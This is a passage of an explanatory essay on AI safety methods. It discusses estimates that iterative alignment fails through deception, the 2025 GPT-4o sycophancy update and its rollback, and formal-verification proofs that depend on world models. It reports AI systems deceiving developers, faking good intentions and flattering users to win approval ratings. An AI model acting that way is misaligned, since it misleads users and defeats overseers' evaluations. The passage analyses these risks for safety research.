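Max Harms, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), considers a favourable case. An AI is about as capable as a thousand very intelligent people, and developers have trained it to accept correction, though imperfectly. A large team reads its reasoning, studies its internal workings and sets traps for it. Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the developers want. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

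$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%$$

Harms presents these numbers as thinking aloud, and concludes only that trial and error would probably, but not certainly, fail. The numbers depend on the dangers being independent. If the dangers tended to occur together, for example because a careful team avoids all of them and a careless one avoids none, the chance of success could be as high as 30%.

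A critic objected that training can reward an AI for reporting that it has searched its own mind for problems, but not for actually searching. Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where a pupil who gets one equation right may be cheating, but cheating becomes less plausible as the teacher sets harder questions, asks for essays and tests the pupil alone. The critic replied that a proxy often measures something else entirely, so the results may not even point in the right direction. The analogy is weaker for values than for ability, because a capable AI could fake good intentions, while a pupil can't fake the ability to solve hard equations unaided.

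### An update that passed its checks

A recent failure shows trial and error working under good conditions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it too flattering and agreeable. Users noticed within days, and on 28 April the company began restoring the earlier version.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. The company later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

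The sycophancy was conspicuous, and OpenAI could reverse it in about a day because it still had the old version. The cause was harder to trace because OpenAI had released several changes together. OpenAI said it would check for sycophancy before future releases, using this failure to anticipate the same error.

Trial and error might not have corrected subtler flattery. As in Dragan's example of the stolen reservation, the training went wrong partly because it relied on people's approval, so a version that flattered people just enough to please them could have scored well both before and after release. The episode therefore supports Wentworth's point about ratings as well as the argument for trial and error.

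### Proofs that depend on a world model

Some researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI is safe before using it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification or has a probability of violating it below some limit.

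Such a proof covers every situation the world model describes, including ones that no tester would think to try. But it holds only for that model. The crane's engineers could use their formula to prove that the sag never exceeds 15 millimetres, and the crane would still jam. Bishop adds that engineers have built few systems with formal proofs, and that the proof tools can have faults too.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this problem is worst where the guarantee matters most. Proving that an AI will never help create a dangerous pathogen, for example, would require a model of how molecules affect the human body. No existing model of biology is nearly complete enough, and nobody could measure a person's condition in the detail such a model would need. Dickson expects strong guarantees about the physical world to remain unattainable,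 and thinks proofs will at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that the approach does not need a complete or perfect model of the world. The model can be cautious, allowing a range of outcomes where knowledge is poor, and developers can start with limited tasks in settings they understand well. The crane's engineers could assume only that the sag at 12 tonnes is between 12 and 20 millimetres. The proof would then fail, and they would know they had to lower the limit or test the beam.

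This reply works if the range includes the truth. A range of 12 to 14 millimetres would have produced another valid proof of a false conclusion, and a model that omits wind would give no range for it. But a wide enough range may rule out every useful action. The approach is therefore most promising where people designed the surroundings, as with a computer chip or a program's memory, and least promising where the AI deals with living things or persuades people.

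A proof can still make the assumptions easier to check, because it has to state them. Developers could then monitor these assumptions during use and hand control to a simpler system when observations no longer match the world model.
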